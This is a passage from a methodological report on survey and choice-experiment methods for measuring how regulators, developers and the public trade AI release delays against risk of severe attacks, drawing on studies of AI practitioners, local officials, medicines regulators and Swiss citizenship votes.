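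Anonymity is harder to protect for regulators and developers, since a job title and a country may identify a respondent. For this reason, Schuett and colleagues did not publish individual demographic data or full written answers.

### Answering for oneself or for the office

An official can answer a release question as a private citizen, as a professional recommending what her agency should do, or as an insider predicting what it will do. The three answers can differ. She might personally want a fast release because she would use the model, recommend a delay because the law requires her to put safety first, and expect the minister to overrule her.

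The questionnaire has to specify one of these roles. For the agency's purpose, the instruction might read: "You are advising the head of your agency. Recommend the release that you think best serves the agency's legal duties, even if you expect a different decision." The instruction should also state those duties. If the law allows the agency to consider only safety, a careful official will ignore hours saved, and her zero coefficient on that attribute will reflect the law rather than her own values.

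Developers need a different instruction. A delay costs their employer revenue, and many own shares in the company, but the profile doesn't include these financial interests. The survey could ask them to advise as if another company had built the model, or add their company's loss as an attribute. The first version shows what they think is good for society, while the second is closer to the decision they face.

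López-Bastida, Ramos-Goñi and colleagues (2019) ran a pilot with a similar instruction in *Using a stated preference discrete choice experiment to assess societal value*. They tested whether a choice experiment could elicit individual preferences from a decision-maker's perspective on public funding for rare-disease drugs. The agency could also have each official answer the same few tasks twice, once for herself and once for her office, in random order. Comparing each official's two sets of answers would require fewer people than comparing two separate groups.

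### Best-worst scaling

In best-worst scaling, respondents see a short list of items and pick the one that matters most to them and the one that matters least. Suppose the agency has five criteria and shows each of 30 officials all five possible lists of four. Each criterion then appears 120 times. The simplest score for a criterion is the number of times officials pick it as most important, minus the number of times they pick it as least important, divided by 120.

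| Criterion | Most important | Least important | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of a severe attack | 84 | 4 | 0.67 |
| Safety testing | 36 | 12 | 0.20 |
| Access | 12 | 30 | −0.15 |
| Delay | 10 | 50 | −0.33 |
| Working time saved | 8 | 54 | −0.38 |

The method suits small groups because two quick picks, the best and worst items in a list of four, settle five of the six possible comparisons. The best item ranks above the other three, and the two middle items rank above the worst.

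A choice model uses the same data more fully. It gives each criterion a value $u$ and assumes that the respondent picks the pair of items with the greatest difference between them, with some random error:

$$P(i \text{ most}, j \text{ least}) = \frac{\exp(u_i - u_j)}{\sum_{k \neq l} \exp(u_k - u_l)}$$

The sum covers all ordered pairs in the list. With values of 1.5 for risk, 0.8 for testing, 0.2 for access and 0 for delay, an official has a 25% chance of picking risk as most important and delay as least important. If she picked at random among the 12 possible pairs, the chance would be 8%.

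The model assumes that a respondent uses one set of values to pick both the most and the least important criterion. But an official might pick the most important criterion for its effect on the public and the least important because it falls outside her job. The analyst can test the assumption by estimating the values separately from each kind of pick and comparing them.

A more serious problem is that the question gives no amounts. Suppose two officials have exactly the preferences in the earlier example, with a coefficient of −0.20 for each 1-in-1,000 of risk and −0.05 for each month of delay. Both think of delays of up to 12 months, which lower utility by 0.60. One imagines that the risk could rise from 1 to 10 in 1,000, a loss of 1.80, and reports that risk is three times as important as delay. The other imagines a rise from 1 to 2 in 1,000, a loss of 0.20, and reports that delay is three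 times as important as risk. Yet they would make the same decision about every release. If a question about "importance" gives no ranges, the analyst cannot interpret the answers without knowing which ranges each person had in mind.

Another version of best-worst scaling does include levels. The official sees one complete release and picks its best and worst features. Flynn and colleagues used this version in their British survey. If the release has a 5 in 1,000 risk, a 12-month delay, independent testing, general access and three hours saved, she might pick independent testing as best and the delay as worst. From her picks over several releases, the analyst can place all the levels on one scale and work out a trade-off between risk and delay. But she never gives anything up in this task, so the trade-off is correct only if the features she notices first would also decide her choice between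 two releases.

### Swing weighting

Swing weighting puts the ranges into the question. The official imagines a release with the worst level on every criterion: a 10 in 1,000 risk, a 12-month delay, testing by the developer only, general access and one hour saved. She may move one criterion to its best level. The move she would make first scores 100, and she scores the others in comparison with it. One official's invented answers might be:

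| Move from worst to best level | Score | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Risk from 10 to 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 40% |
| Testing from developer only to independent | 50 | 20% |
| Delay from 12 months to none | 40 | 16% |
| Time saved from 1 to 5 hours | 35 | 14% |
| Access from general to vetted | 25 | 10% |

The scores give a trade-off directly. The risk falls by nine steps of 1 in 1,000, worth $100/9 = 11.1$ points each. The delay falls by 12 months, worth $40/12 = 3.3$ points per month. She would therefore accept about 3.3 months of delay for each 1-in-1,000 cut in risk. People usually give round numbers, which affects the result. If she had scored the delay at 30, the answer would be 4.4 months, and at 50 it would be 2.7.

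Swing weighting produces a full set of preference weights for each person, so the agency can use it with five officials or with one chief executive. A choice model attributes odd answers to random error, but swing weighting has no error term, so it treats every score as exact and gives no margin of error. It also assumes that the contributions of the criteria add up and, in the calculation above, that each month of delay matters equally. The interviewer can test the second assumption by asking whether cutting the delay from 12 months to six is worth more than cutting it from six months to none.

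The interviewer can also check her scores by asking her to choose between two releases. By her scores, reducing the risk is worth 100 points, and independent testing and no delay are together worth 90. She should therefore prefer a release that only reduces the risk over one that only adds independent testing and avoids the delay. If she picks the other release, the interviewer shows her the conflict, and she can revise her scores or her choice.

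Some officials will score "safety" at 100 regardless of how much the risk changes. To detect this, the interviewer can repeat the exercise with a smaller range, such as a risk that falls only from 10 to 9 in 1,000. Judging by an official's first answers, that move is worth 11 points, less than any other move in the table. If she still chooses it first, she has probably ignored the range.

Each official should choose her own starting point, so the questionnaire shouldn't specify which end of each range is worse. One official may regard vetted access as a safeguard and another as an unfair restriction, and someone who wants AI to slow down may prefer the 12-month delay. If the agency holds a workshop, participants should write down their scores before the discussion, since junior staff may otherwise follow their superiors.

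### Threshold questions

In a threshold question, the interviewer changes one number until the respondent changes her mind. In the example, the interviewer asks the official to choose either a release with a 12-month delay and a 1 in 1,000 risk, or an immediate release with a higher risk. Everything else is the same. The official prefers the immediate release at 2 in 1,000, so the interviewer raises the risk one step at a time. The official still prefers it at 4 in 1,000 but rejects it at 5 in 1,000.

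She would thus accept an added risk of between 3 and 4 in 1,000 to avoid a year's delay. Equivalently, she would accept between three and four months of delay for each 1-in-1,000 cut in risk, which agrees with the 3.3 months from her swing weights. In the earlier notation, her ratio $B/H$ is between 0.003 and 0.004.

The interviewer can also replace the delayed release with the option to release neither model. This lets the interviewer find the highest risk at which the official would accept any release with the stated benefits, which is close to what a regulator needs to set a limit.

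Threshold questions rely on people having a definite limit and answering without mistakes, since one careless refusal ends the series. The starting point can also influence the answer, because a risk of 5 in 1,000 looks high after 2 in 1,000 and low after 10 in 1,000. The interviewer can go up from 2 in one series and down from 10 in another, and report the gap between the two limits as a measure of uncertainty. If an official refuses the first increase or accepts every one, the interviewer needs to widen the range or ask why.

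Each series of threshold questions covers only two criteria. To express delay, testing, access and time saved in terms of risk, the agency would need four series, and it still wouldn't learn whether the trade-off between two criteria depends on a third. Swing weighting covers all the criteria more quickly, so threshold questions make more sense as a check on the one or two trade-offs that matter most.

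### What surveys of AI practitioners found

Surveys of people who build AI have mostly measured attitudes. *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* (Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues, 2022) came closest to measuring trade-offs. After attention checks, it compared 516 people from a representative American sample, 607 crowdworkers and 140 AI practitioners. Nearly all the practitioners came from an open call on Twitter, and the rest from mailing lists at a large technology company.

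Respondents first picked the five most important of 12 values. In the representative sample, 76% picked safety. Practitioners picked safety and performance less often, and fairness, dignity and inclusiveness more often. They also rated most values as less important when the questions described a particular system, such as one that predicts disease or recommends films. The questions didn't specify how much each value could vary, so a practitioner who rates safety lower may care less about harm, or may think that a film recommender can cause little.

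In the last task, respondents chose which of two conflicting values developers should put first. For example, collecting less sensitive data would protect privacy but might make predictions less accurate. Majorities in every group put safety before autonomy and before transparency. After Jakesch and colleagues controlled for the scenario and respondents' backgrounds, practitioners did not differ from the public at the 1% significance level on any of the five conflicts, but with only 140 practitioners, the study could have missed moderate differences. The task also didn't specify how much of each value was at stake, so the answers show which value people put first but not how much accuracy they would give up for a given gain in privacy.

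About half of the practitioners called themselves liberal, compared with about a quarter of the public. The researchers estimated that this explained 27% of the difference in how the two groups evaluated fairness. A survey of laboratory staff should therefore record politics and background. Otherwise, researchers may mistake differences in who takes these jobs for effects of the jobs themselves.

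An older survey covered publication, which is closer to a release decision. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) questioned 524 researchers with papers at two leading machine-learning conferences in autumn 2019, 17% of those they had contacted. Of the respondents, 59% supported a review before publication for work with some chance of harm. While 84% said researchers must always share a high-level description of their methods, only 22% said the same of the trained model. Because the question was about what researchers must always share, the other 78% might still favour sharing most models. Respondents also weren't told how dangerous the model was or what anyone would lose if it stayed private. Models were also so much weaker in 2019 that the figure is now mainly of historical interest.

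Zhang and colleagues also asked researchers and the American public to rate the importance of various problems from 0 to 3. Researchers gave the risks of competition between the United States and China an average of 1.8, while the public gave them 2.5. Zhang and colleagues suggest that researchers may have taken the risk seriously but doubted that careful management by companies and governments would help. If so, the gap partly reflects different forecasts rather than different priorities. Baldwin and colleagues' more recent survey, from August and September 2024, measured how familiar people were with ethical principles and what they did about them, but did not ask about trade-offs.

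### What surveys of officials found

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected local officials in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and 504 in 2023. Support for regulating AI rose from 56% to 74% overall, and from 43% to 68% among Republicans. The share who expected AI's overall effect by 2100 to be negative also rose, from 35% to 55%. Officials may have wanted more regulation only because they expected more harm, and a survey of attitudes cannot rule this out.

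In the same survey, 52% of officials felt they knew too little to make decisions about AI, and 57% thought they were unlikely to have to make any in the next few years. Their answers are a poor guide to how specialists in a testing body would weigh a release, but they suggest that an agency should not assume every official has a settled view.

In late 2021 and early 2022, Jacobson and colleagues asked state legislators to choose between two statements about AI. The first was that AI's benefits for innovation are tremendous and its social and ethical risks would not be too difficult to address. The second was that the risks are a major concern that efforts to innovate should take more seriously. Of those who answered, 73% chose the second, with little difference between the parties. These answers may not reflect how legislators weigh innovation against safety, because the first statement includes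 a forecast that the risks are manageable. A legislator who valued innovation highly could still reject the statement because she disagreed with the forecast.

The parties differed more over means. Among Democrats, 67% supported formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. Legislative offices took part, so some answers may have come from staff. Survey instructions should therefore specify whose judgement to give.

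Abendroth-Dias's *Who, why, and when to regulate AI?* covers a wider range of people in the EU and the United States. She interviewed 65 experts and officials, then ran a survey experiment with 1,310 participants. Respondents across the two parts included policymakers, technology regulators, lobbyists and members of the public. Each participant in the experiment read about one randomly chosen type of risk. Descriptions of disinformation and online child safety moved conservatives' attitudes to regulation more than liberals'. The experiment again measured support for regulation rather than views on release, but it shows that a survey's choice of example can affect the answers. A release survey that describes "a severe attack" should therefore give regulators and the public the same description.

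### Views on thresholds and regulation

Schuett and colleagues asked experts questions much closer to a release decision. In September and October 2024, the experts rated their agreement with 98 statements about thresholds, predefined points above which a developer must take extra precautions. The scale ran from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). About a quarter of those who gave their sector worked in the public sector and slightly fewer in the private sector.

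On average, the experts agreed that thresholds based on the probability and severity of harm should inform deployment decisions (1.22). They were neutral on whether exceeding such a threshold should automatically block deployment (0.00), mainly because methods for estimating risk are unreliable. They firmly rejected thresholds set by AI companies alone (−1.43). They mildly supported using expert opinion (0.63) and cost-benefit analysis (0.59) to justify a risk threshold, but were neutral on using the risks that people appear to accept in everyday life (−0.02). Many of these experts might therefore hesitate to base a limit on the public's preferences, at least those revealed by activities such as driving.

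Private-sector experts tended to disagree with separate thresholds for models whose parameters are widely available (−0.42), while the others tended to agree (0.52). They also agreed less strongly that companies should have to notify an independent public body after exceeding a capability threshold (0.50 compared with 1.33). These gaps are large, but only about 25 respondents said they worked in the private sector, and that category covers far more than frontier developers. Schuett and colleagues measured only attitudes, so of two experts who strongly agree that a threshold should exist, one could put it at 1 in 1,000 and the other at 1 in a million.

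Organisations also state their preferences formally in public consultations, such as the one the European Commission held in 2020 on the rules that became the EU AI Act. Researchers analysed 505 submissions from companies, campaign groups, universities and other bodies in the EU. On a scale from 1 to 5, businesses rated the importance of mandatory requirements at 4.18 on average, compared with 4.54 for academic institutions and 4.72 for non-governmental organisations. Technology companies averaged 4.06 and other businesses 4.22, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap between businesses and other respondents was wider in countries with stronger commercial AI sectors.

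Each submission gives an organisation's position, so the role in which respondents answered is clear. But an organisation that wants to influence a law has reason to answer strategically. The questions also gave no drawbacks to the requirements, which may be why even businesses scored close to the maximum. The answers therefore don't show how much innovation any of these groups would give up for more protection.

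### Choice experiments with medicines regulators

Medicines regulators make decisions similar to the agency's. They weigh a benefit to many people against a small chance of serious harm, and they can ask for more evidence, which delays the decision. They have used preference studies for some time, though mostly to learn what patients prefer. PREFER, a European research consortium that ran from 2016 to 2022, wrote recommendations for industry and regulators on when and how to assess patients' preferences. In a few studies, the regulators themselves were the respondents.

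The Dutch survey asked regulators, doctors and patients which of two hypothetical drugs, with different benefits and risks, they preferred for a typical patient with type 2 diabetes. Specifying a typical patient was useful because a regulator normally thinks about a whole population, a doctor about the person in front of her and a patient about herself. When everyone considers the same patient, differences between the groups are more likely to reflect their values. A release survey could likewise ask the public, officials and developers to choose on behalf of the whole country.

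Pignatti, Josephson and colleagues (2025), in *Expedited Approval in Oncology*, studied an even closer problem, the early approval of treatments for advanced cancer. They surveyed assessors and experts from the European Medicines Agency's network, first collecting general attitudes on a five-point scale and then using a conjoint exercise to examine trade-offs. This order makes sense for AI too, because attitude questions alone would leave the same gap as the surveys of AI officials.

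Linley and Hughes (2013), in *Decision-Makers’ Preferences for Approving New Medicines in Wales*, compared stated preferences with real decisions. They ran a discrete choice experiment with members of the committee that advises on the use of new medicines in the Welsh health service. Members would trade some cost-effectiveness and some health gain, measured in quality-adjusted life years, for other things. On average, their stated preferences appeared consistent with the committee's actual behaviour. Linley and Hughes report that no earlier study of national decision-makers had made this comparison. *Reimbursement decisions for new medicines*, a doctoral thesis, also finds this willingness to make trade-offs, both in a choice experiment and in an analysis of revealed preferences.

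This is encouraging, but the average can agree even when individual decisions do not. Linley and Hughes point out that many considerations may influence each recommendation to varying degrees. Research on similar committees in Australia, England and Wales also found a possible mismatch between survey answers and past decisions. Equity appeared to be an important factor in surveys, alongside clinical benefit and cost-effectiveness, but its role in past decisions was unclear. Those decisions usually depended on trust in the clinical evidence and, where it applied, cost-effectiveness. Committee members may overstate their concern for equity, or past cases may have differed too little in equity for its effect to show.

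An AI agency couldn't yet repeat the Welsh comparison, because its officials have no long record of release decisions. It could describe the four company decisions of 2026 in terms of its attributes and check whether the developers' stated weights predict what they did. But if each case had two equally likely outcomes, guessing would get all four right about 6% of the time. The developers would also recognise their own decisions, so the agency should use other profiles to elicit their weights. In the long term, the agency would do better to record its officials' weights now and compare them with each release decision it makes later.

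## How far hypothetical choices can be trusted

People who answer the agency's survey do not face the delays they choose. Their answers may therefore show hypothetical bias, the difference between what people say they would choose and what they choose when the choice is real. This bias could distort the trade-off of four months of delay for each 1-in-1,000 cut in risk, the share of people who would accept a release, or both. Comparisons with real behaviour suggest that the relative effects of attributes can be trusted more than the shares. But these comparisons involve votes, vaccinations and screening tests, which people understand much better than the release of a frontier model.

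### Why stated and real choices differ

A careless answer has no consequences for the respondent, so she may think about the question for only half a minute. Even if she answers sincerely, she may mispredict her own behaviour. People tend to commit to a demanding course of action when it is far off and to abandon it as the time approaches. A survey respondent who accepts a 12-month delay to a model's release may resent the delay once the model is finished and in the news.

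People also like to look responsible, so they find it easier to tell a researcher that safety comes first than to admit they would accept a slightly higher chance of an attack in exchange for three hours a week. Others may answer strategically to push the agency towards a decision they want. Many have never thought about delaying an AI model, so they form a preference while they answer.

These causes affect different results. Careless answers shrink all the coefficients by a similar proportion, so the trade-offs stay roughly intact. People who want to look responsible inflate only the risk coefficient, which makes them appear willing to wait longer than they are. Strategic answers can distort any coefficient, and preferences that people form during the survey may depend on its wording.

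The real choice corresponding to a survey answer is also less clear here than in a shop. Suppose a survey respondent favours a 12-month delay but signs up for the next model on the day it comes out. She hasn't contradicted herself, because abstaining alone wouldn't reduce the risk, while a rule would reduce it for everyone. The right comparison for her answer is a binding vote on the rule, rather than sign-ups or subscriptions, which show how much people want to use a model.

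### Incentives to answer truthfully

The economists Richard Carson and Theodore Groves think the word "hypothetical" has confused the debate. *Incentive and information properties of preference questions* (Carson and Groves, 2011) restates and extends their 2007 theory, which divides survey questions into consequential and inconsequential ones. A question is consequential if the respondent believes her answer might influence a decision and cares about the result. She then has a reason to use her answer to get what she wants. If the question is inconsequential, every answer serves her equally well, so economic theory can't predict which one she will give.

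Respondents can sometimes gain by answering a consequential question untruthfully. Answering truthfully is the best strategy in a fairly narrow case: the respondent answers one question with two options, the government will carry out one of them, she can't avoid the costs of the option it adopts, and her answer affects no other decision. Suppose the agency asks, under these conditions, whether the next frontier model should go on sale immediately or after six months of independent testing. A respondent who prefers the testing gains nothing by choosing immediate release.

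Adding a third option, "neither", can give a respondent a reason to answer untruthfully. Suppose she likes the tested release best, no release second and immediate release least. If she expects few people to support the tested release, she may choose "neither" to block the immediate one, much as a voter deserts a candidate who cannot win. If she has no idea what others will choose, answering truthfully is still her best strategy. The agency needs the "neither" option to learn whether people accept any release at all, but including it weakens the incentive to be truthful. One compromise is to estimate the trade-offs from tasks with two releases and ask separately whether each release is acceptable.

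Asking respondents to complete a series of choice tasks creates another problem. Carson and Groves point out that a person who has seen a public good offered at a low price may reasonably refuse it later at a higher one. The same can happen with delay. A respondent who sees independent testing with no delay in the second task may reject the same testing with a 12-month delay in the fifth, because she now thinks the government could have it sooner. Such refusals inflate the delay coefficient, even though respondents don't mind waiting any more than before. In a laboratory, researchers can discourage this by promising to act on one randomly chosen task, but survey respondents may not believe that an agency would ignore the rest of its data.

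For ordinary citizens, the main worry is that one answer in a thousand hardly matters. In the theory, any chance of influence is enough. Carson and Groves describe an experiment in which support for a public good was higher when the vote had no chance of being binding. When there was some chance, support did not depend on how large it was. *Consequentiality* (Carson, Groves and List, 2014) reports a field experiment on voting that also fits the theory, although it may be a later account of the same experiment.

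*Truth in Consequentiality* sets out general conditions under which people have reason to answer a series of two-option questions truthfully. It tests those conditions in a field experiment whose versions ranged from financially binding choices to choices with no direct financial consequences. Truthful answers appeared possible if respondents saw more than a weak chance of influencing policy. Citizens who regard the agency's survey as a formality may not see that much chance.

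Developers, by contrast, have strong reasons to slant their answers, because they care about the rules and know that the agency will read their answers closely. Suppose the agency asks 20 developers how much delay they would accept for a 1-in-1,000 cut in risk and plans to base a rule on the average. All 20 would accept four months, but five of them answer "none" to keep the rule lenient. The average falls to three months, while the median stays at four and would move only if about half of them exaggerated. The agency should therefore announce in advance that it will use the median. A company with an excellent testing team might instead slant its answers towards strict requirements that its rivals would struggle to meet.

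Strategic answers are also hard to detect afterwards. Tests that compare stated and real preferences usually allow the coefficients to differ by a constant scale factor, and Carson and Groves warn that these tests often cannot distinguish strategic answers from a change in scale. If a developer occasionally picks her second choice for tactical reasons, her answers will look inconsistent rather than strategic.

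### Swiss votes on citizenship

The best-known test of conjoint analysis against real decisions uses Swiss referendums on citizenship. Until 2003, some municipalities voted on individual immigrants' applications. Voters received a leaflet describing each applicant's age, sex, education, origin, language skills and integration, then accepted or rejected the applicant by secret ballot. In 2014, Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto showed similar descriptions to 1,979 citizens of the same municipalities (*Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, 2015). They analysed the answers of people aged 30 or over who said they had voted in such referendums.

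The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five designs, each with ten tasks. The designs described applicants in either a table or a short paragraph, called a vignette, and showed one or two applicants at a time. A separate sample of students and university staff in Zurich completed only the forced-choice design. For each design, the researchers compared 21 effects, such as the effect of coming from Turkey instead of the Netherlands, with the same effects in the real votes.

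| Design | Average gap (points) | Largest gap (points) | Correlation of predictions with real votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two applicants in a table, accept or reject each | 2 | 9 | 0.44 |
| Two applicants in a table, forced choice | 4 | 21 | 0.34 |
| Two vignettes, accept or reject each | 3 | 15 | 0.29 |
| One applicant in a table | 5 | 19 | 0.29 |
| One vignette | 4 | 17 | 0.26 |
| Two applicants in a table, forced choice, student sample | 7 | 28 | 0.13 |

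In the real votes, applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia were 15 to 19 percentage points more likely to be rejected than similar Dutch applicants. The best design reproduced this penalty almost exactly, even though people might want to hide such a prejudice from a researcher. The single vignette looked most like the real leaflet but showed no statistically significant effect of origin. Students showed no penalty for Turkish or Yugoslav applicants, so even a good design can give misleading results when respondents are chosen for convenience.

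This test supports more trust in the direction of large effects than in rankings or levels. The best design got those directions right and correctly put origin far ahead of everything else. It was less good at ranking individual applicants, with predictions that had a correlation of 0.44 with the real rejection rates, compared with 0.58 for a model fitted to the votes themselves. It was poor at predicting levels, implying that voters would reject 21% of applicants when they had rejected 37%.

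Even the effects did not match perfectly. A joint test of all 21 effects gives an F-statistic of 2.55 for the best design, and values above about 1.6 are statistically significant. The forced-choice design, which is closest to the agency's questionnaire, exaggerated the advantage of applicants born in Switzerland by about 21 points. An agency following the best design would show two releases side by side and ask respondents to accept or reject each.

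An error in the level can matter a great deal for a release decision. The gap between 21% and 37% is 0.79 on the log-odds scale that a logit uses. In the earlier example with releases A, B and neither, 33% of people choose neither. If the survey understated the appeal of "neither" by the same 0.79, the true figure would be 53%, and a majority would reject both releases. The trade-off between risk and delay would remain four months.

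### Health choices

Health researchers can check a choice experiment's predictions by following up with participants to see whether, for example, they got vaccinated or tested. Quaife, Terris-Prestholt and colleagues (2018), in *How well do discrete choice experiments predict health choices?*, found eight studies that compared predictions with real choices, and pooled six of them. In the pooled results, the predictions identified 88% of the people who went on to use a service (the sensitivity) but only 34% of those who declined it (the specificity).

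Across the 844 observations, the predictions were right 636 times, or 75%. But 638 of those people did use the service, so predicting that everyone would use it would have been right slightly more often. That comparison is a little unfair, because it requires knowing in advance that most people will use the service, but it shows that a high success rate can mean very little when one outcome is much more common than the other.

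The predicted shares could be badly wrong in either direction. The individual figures in the review imply that a British experiment on health checks in pharmacies predicted 69% uptake, when actual uptake was 27%. A study of chlamydia screening predicted 81% uptake, and actual uptake was 96%. Selection may also have made some of the results look better than they should, because the vaccination study and a study of a lifestyle programme obtained real choices from only about a quarter of their respondents. The only experiment with professional decision-makers, the one with the Welsh medicines committee, predicted correctly 64% of the time.

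Zhang, Ho and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise in *Prediction accuracy of discrete choice experiments in health-related research*, pooling ten studies. Sensitivity was 89%, almost the same as before, and specificity was 52%. The improvement in specificity is uncertain because the plausible range for the new figure, 32% to 72%, overlaps with the old one. Refusals were identified better in experiments run in clinics and by models that allowed people to differ in their preferences and consistency. *Are Healthcare Choices Predictable?* also concludes that choice experiments can predict choices only if the model allows for such differences. It tested six experiments on flu vaccination and bowel cancer screening, and in its promising results the predictions were correct for more than 93% of choices.

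None of this directly validates a figure such as four months of delay. Zhang and colleagues looked for checks on trade-offs in all 14 studies they reviewed and found none. A broader review, *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (Haghani, 2021), offers some reassurance. It found that bias was often negligible in health, common and substantial in consumer research and transport, and mixed in environmental studies. In many studies across these fields, bias appeared in total willingness to pay and in the share of people who opted in, but not in the rates at which people traded one attribute for another, once these were corrected for scale. This is the same pattern as in Switzerland.

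The agency should therefore have some confidence that independent testing makes a release more attractive, somewhat less in the number of months people would wait for it, and very little in a forecast that 67% of the public would accept one of two releases. Bogiatzis-Gibbons takes a similar view of his own survey about software for social workers. The tools in it are fictional, so he considers the predicted shares for particular tools unlikely to be meaningful.

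### Hold-out tasks

When researchers have no real choices to compare against, they often test a model on hold-out tasks, which are choice tasks left out of the estimation. The agency could fit its model to seven of each respondent's eight answers and see how well it predicts the eighth. If the model predicts that 74% of people will choose release B in that task and 75% do, the model passes.

Predicting hold-out answers is a useful check on the model, because a logit that wrongly leaves out an interaction between risk and delay may predict badly when both are high. But passing the test shows that respondents answered the last question in the same way as the others, and any bias that runs through the survey will affect all of their answers. Suppose the wish to look responsible doubles the risk coefficient, from −0.10 in a secret ballot to −0.20 in the survey. The model estimated from the survey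 will predict that 75% choose B over A, and 75% will choose B in the hold-out question. In the ballot, 67% would choose B, and people would accept two months of delay per 1-in-1,000 cut in risk instead of four.

A harder hold-out task would change something that shouldn't affect respondents' choices. The agency could present the task a week later, describe the releases in a mock news report instead of a table, or let respondents answer by anonymous sealed ballot. If the model still predicts well, at least its accuracy doesn't depend on how or when the original questions were asked.

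### Small risks and unfamiliar harm

People who read "5 in 1,000" may register only that the risk is medium, so their answers may barely change when the size of the benefit or harm changes. Researchers call this insensitivity to scope. It could be the most serious problem for surveys about AI releases, because the agency wants to know how much delay a given reduction in risk is worth. The Australian questions about a ten-year delay could not rule it out, because every respondent saw the same reduction.

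A test needs two versions of the questionnaire, one showing half the respondents risks of 1, 5 and 10 in 1,000 and the other showing the rest 1, 5 and 10 in 10,000. With the earlier coefficients, respondents should choose a release at the lowest risk over an otherwise identical one at the highest risk 86% of the time in the first half and 54% in the second. If they only notice low, medium and high, they will choose the lowest-risk release 86% of the time in both halves. The agency would then calculate from the first half that people accept 4 months of delay for a 1-in-1,000 cut in risk, and from the second that they accept 40 months.

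An intermediate result seems more likely. If people in the second half chose the safer release 70% of the time, the trade-off there would be about 19 months. They would be reacting to the numbers, but far too weakly for one rate to apply to both ranges, so the agency should not quote its four-month figure for a model with a risk of 1 in 10,000. Each person should see only one of the two versions, because someone who sees both will realise that she is supposed to treat them differently and may do so only to appear consistent.

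Respondents also have no experience of the severe attack in the agency's scenario, whereas a patient who has felt sick after taking a drug knows what that side effect is like. *Are Healthcare Choices Predictable?* reports that people's numeracy and their experience with the treatment seemed crucial to how well researchers could predict their choices. If that holds more generally, choices about AI releases should be harder to predict than choices about flu vaccines. A fuller description of the attack would help people imagine it, but a vivid story about one hospital could also make them forget that the chance is 5 in 1,000.

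There are no real choices against which to calibrate the survey answers. Bogiatzis-Gibbons notes that most people will never procure an AI system, so suitable data on real behaviour are unlikely ever to exist. The closest substitute would be a public vote. If a state or city put an AI rule on the ballot, the agency could run its survey tasks there shortly before the vote and include the exact choice voters will face. Carson and Groves report that a small number of such comparisons on other subjects found close agreement between surveys and referendums. However, a single vote would test only the predicted share of support for one proposal, leaving the rest of the model untested.

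Opinion may also change too fast for a test to stay valid. The Swiss comparison worked despite a gap of more than ten years, partly because attitudes to immigration had been fairly stable. The surveys of American local officials found that views on AI regulation have changed much faster. The effect of a major incident on people's answers might also fade within months, so the agency should repeat a few tasks before relying on estimates that are a year old.

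### Preferences formed while answering

If people form their preferences during the survey, they have no stable preferences for it to measure. Their answers then depend on what the questionnaire makes them think about, and facing trade-offs in the survey could itself change their priorities.

An experiment planned in China would test whether making hypothetical choices changes how important people say their objectives are. An and Zhu (2026), in *Justifying Privacy Intrusions through AI Policy Trade-offs*, intend to ask 2,000 people to rate the importance of traffic efficiency, traffic safety and the privacy of personal data, each on a scale from 1 to 9. Then 1,800 of them will make two choices between AI traffic management systems that differ in efficiency, safety and the data they collect. The other 200 will read a neutral description of such systems with no trade-offs. Everyone will then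 rate the three objectives again. The registry entry, last updated in March 2026, gives an end date of 31 December and no results.

The comparison between the groups matters because people's ratings can change when they answer the same question twice. With 200 people in the control group, the experiment can reliably detect an average change as small as about a fifth of a standard deviation. With two equal groups of 1,000, it could detect a change of about an eighth. An and Zhu presumably chose the unequal split because they also want to compare the 56 possible pairings of systems, and this split gives each pairing about 32 people.

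If people rate privacy as less important after the choices, they may have discovered that they care more about road deaths than they had thought, or they may have concluded that the systems collect less data than they had feared. Importance ratings don't specify amounts of data collection or road deaths, so the agency could get a clearer answer by repeating a choice task with fixed levels. It could give half its respondents practice tasks on releases first, then compare the trade-offs both halves make in the tasks that follow.

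If people change their answers after considering the drawbacks, that does not necessarily discredit the later answers. A minister might reasonably care more about those than about first reactions. However, the results would then describe people who have thought about the question, which most citizens reacting to the real decision will not have done.

### Remedies

Researchers have tried to reduce hypothetical bias with cheap-talk scripts, which warn respondents before they choose that people often say yes in surveys and then refuse when they have to pay. Quaife and colleagues cite earlier reviews in which the median bias in willingness to pay ranged from 25% to 300%, and describe the results of cheap talk and similar methods as mixed. Carson and Groves call the effects of cheap talk erratic. They argue that a fall in willingness to pay after the warning does not prove that the warning removed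 a bias, because respondents may take it as a hint that the product is poor or that others will avoid paying. Carson and Groves see more merit in a softer version that reminds people to consider their budget.

To warn respondents about bias in a release survey, the agency would have to tell them which way answers tend to err. If it told them that people often claim they would wait longer than they really would, the delay they call acceptable would probably fall. But if it fell from four months to three, nobody could tell whether the first figure had been too high or the second was too low. A neutral reminder of both the wait and the risk is safer, but it might not change the answers.

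With a certainty scale, people rate how sure they are of each choice, and the analyst discounts the uncertain answers, usually by counting an uncertain yes as a no. Carson and Groves describe an experiment by Vossler and McKee in which the researchers had fixed the value of each option for the participants, who therefore had no reason to be unsure. The participants still appeared uncertain when asked how sure they were. A choice between two releases also has no natural "no" to which the analyst can move uncertain answers. Suppose 60% choose a delayed release and 40% an immediate one, and a third of each group is unsure. Support for delay falls to 40% if the analyst moves its unsure supporters to the other side, but rises to 73% if she instead moves the unsure supporters of immediate release. It makes more sense to report the uncertain answers separately.

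A consequentiality script tells respondents who will use the results and for what decision. This remedy has the best theoretical support, and the field experiments suggest that it can work if people believe it. The agency has to be truthful, so it can promise to publish the results and give them to the minister, but it cannot promise that they will decide anything. At the end of the survey, it should ask respondents how likely they think the survey is to affect policy. To measure the effect of that belief, the agency would need to randomly assign respondents a stronger or a weaker script, both of them true, and compare the trade-offs the two groups make. Comparing believers with sceptics is not enough, since people who trust the government may also have different views on AI.

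Showing options side by side is a more ordinary remedy, and the Swiss study measured its effect. When respondents saw one applicant at a time, 72% accepted every applicant, a sign that many were not really considering the descriptions. When they saw two applicants in a table, 56% did. People who saw pairs also spent about 60% more time on the tasks but did not complain more about the survey's length or difficulty. Estimates from pairs in a table differed from the real effects by an average of 2 points, compared with 5 points for single applicants in a table.

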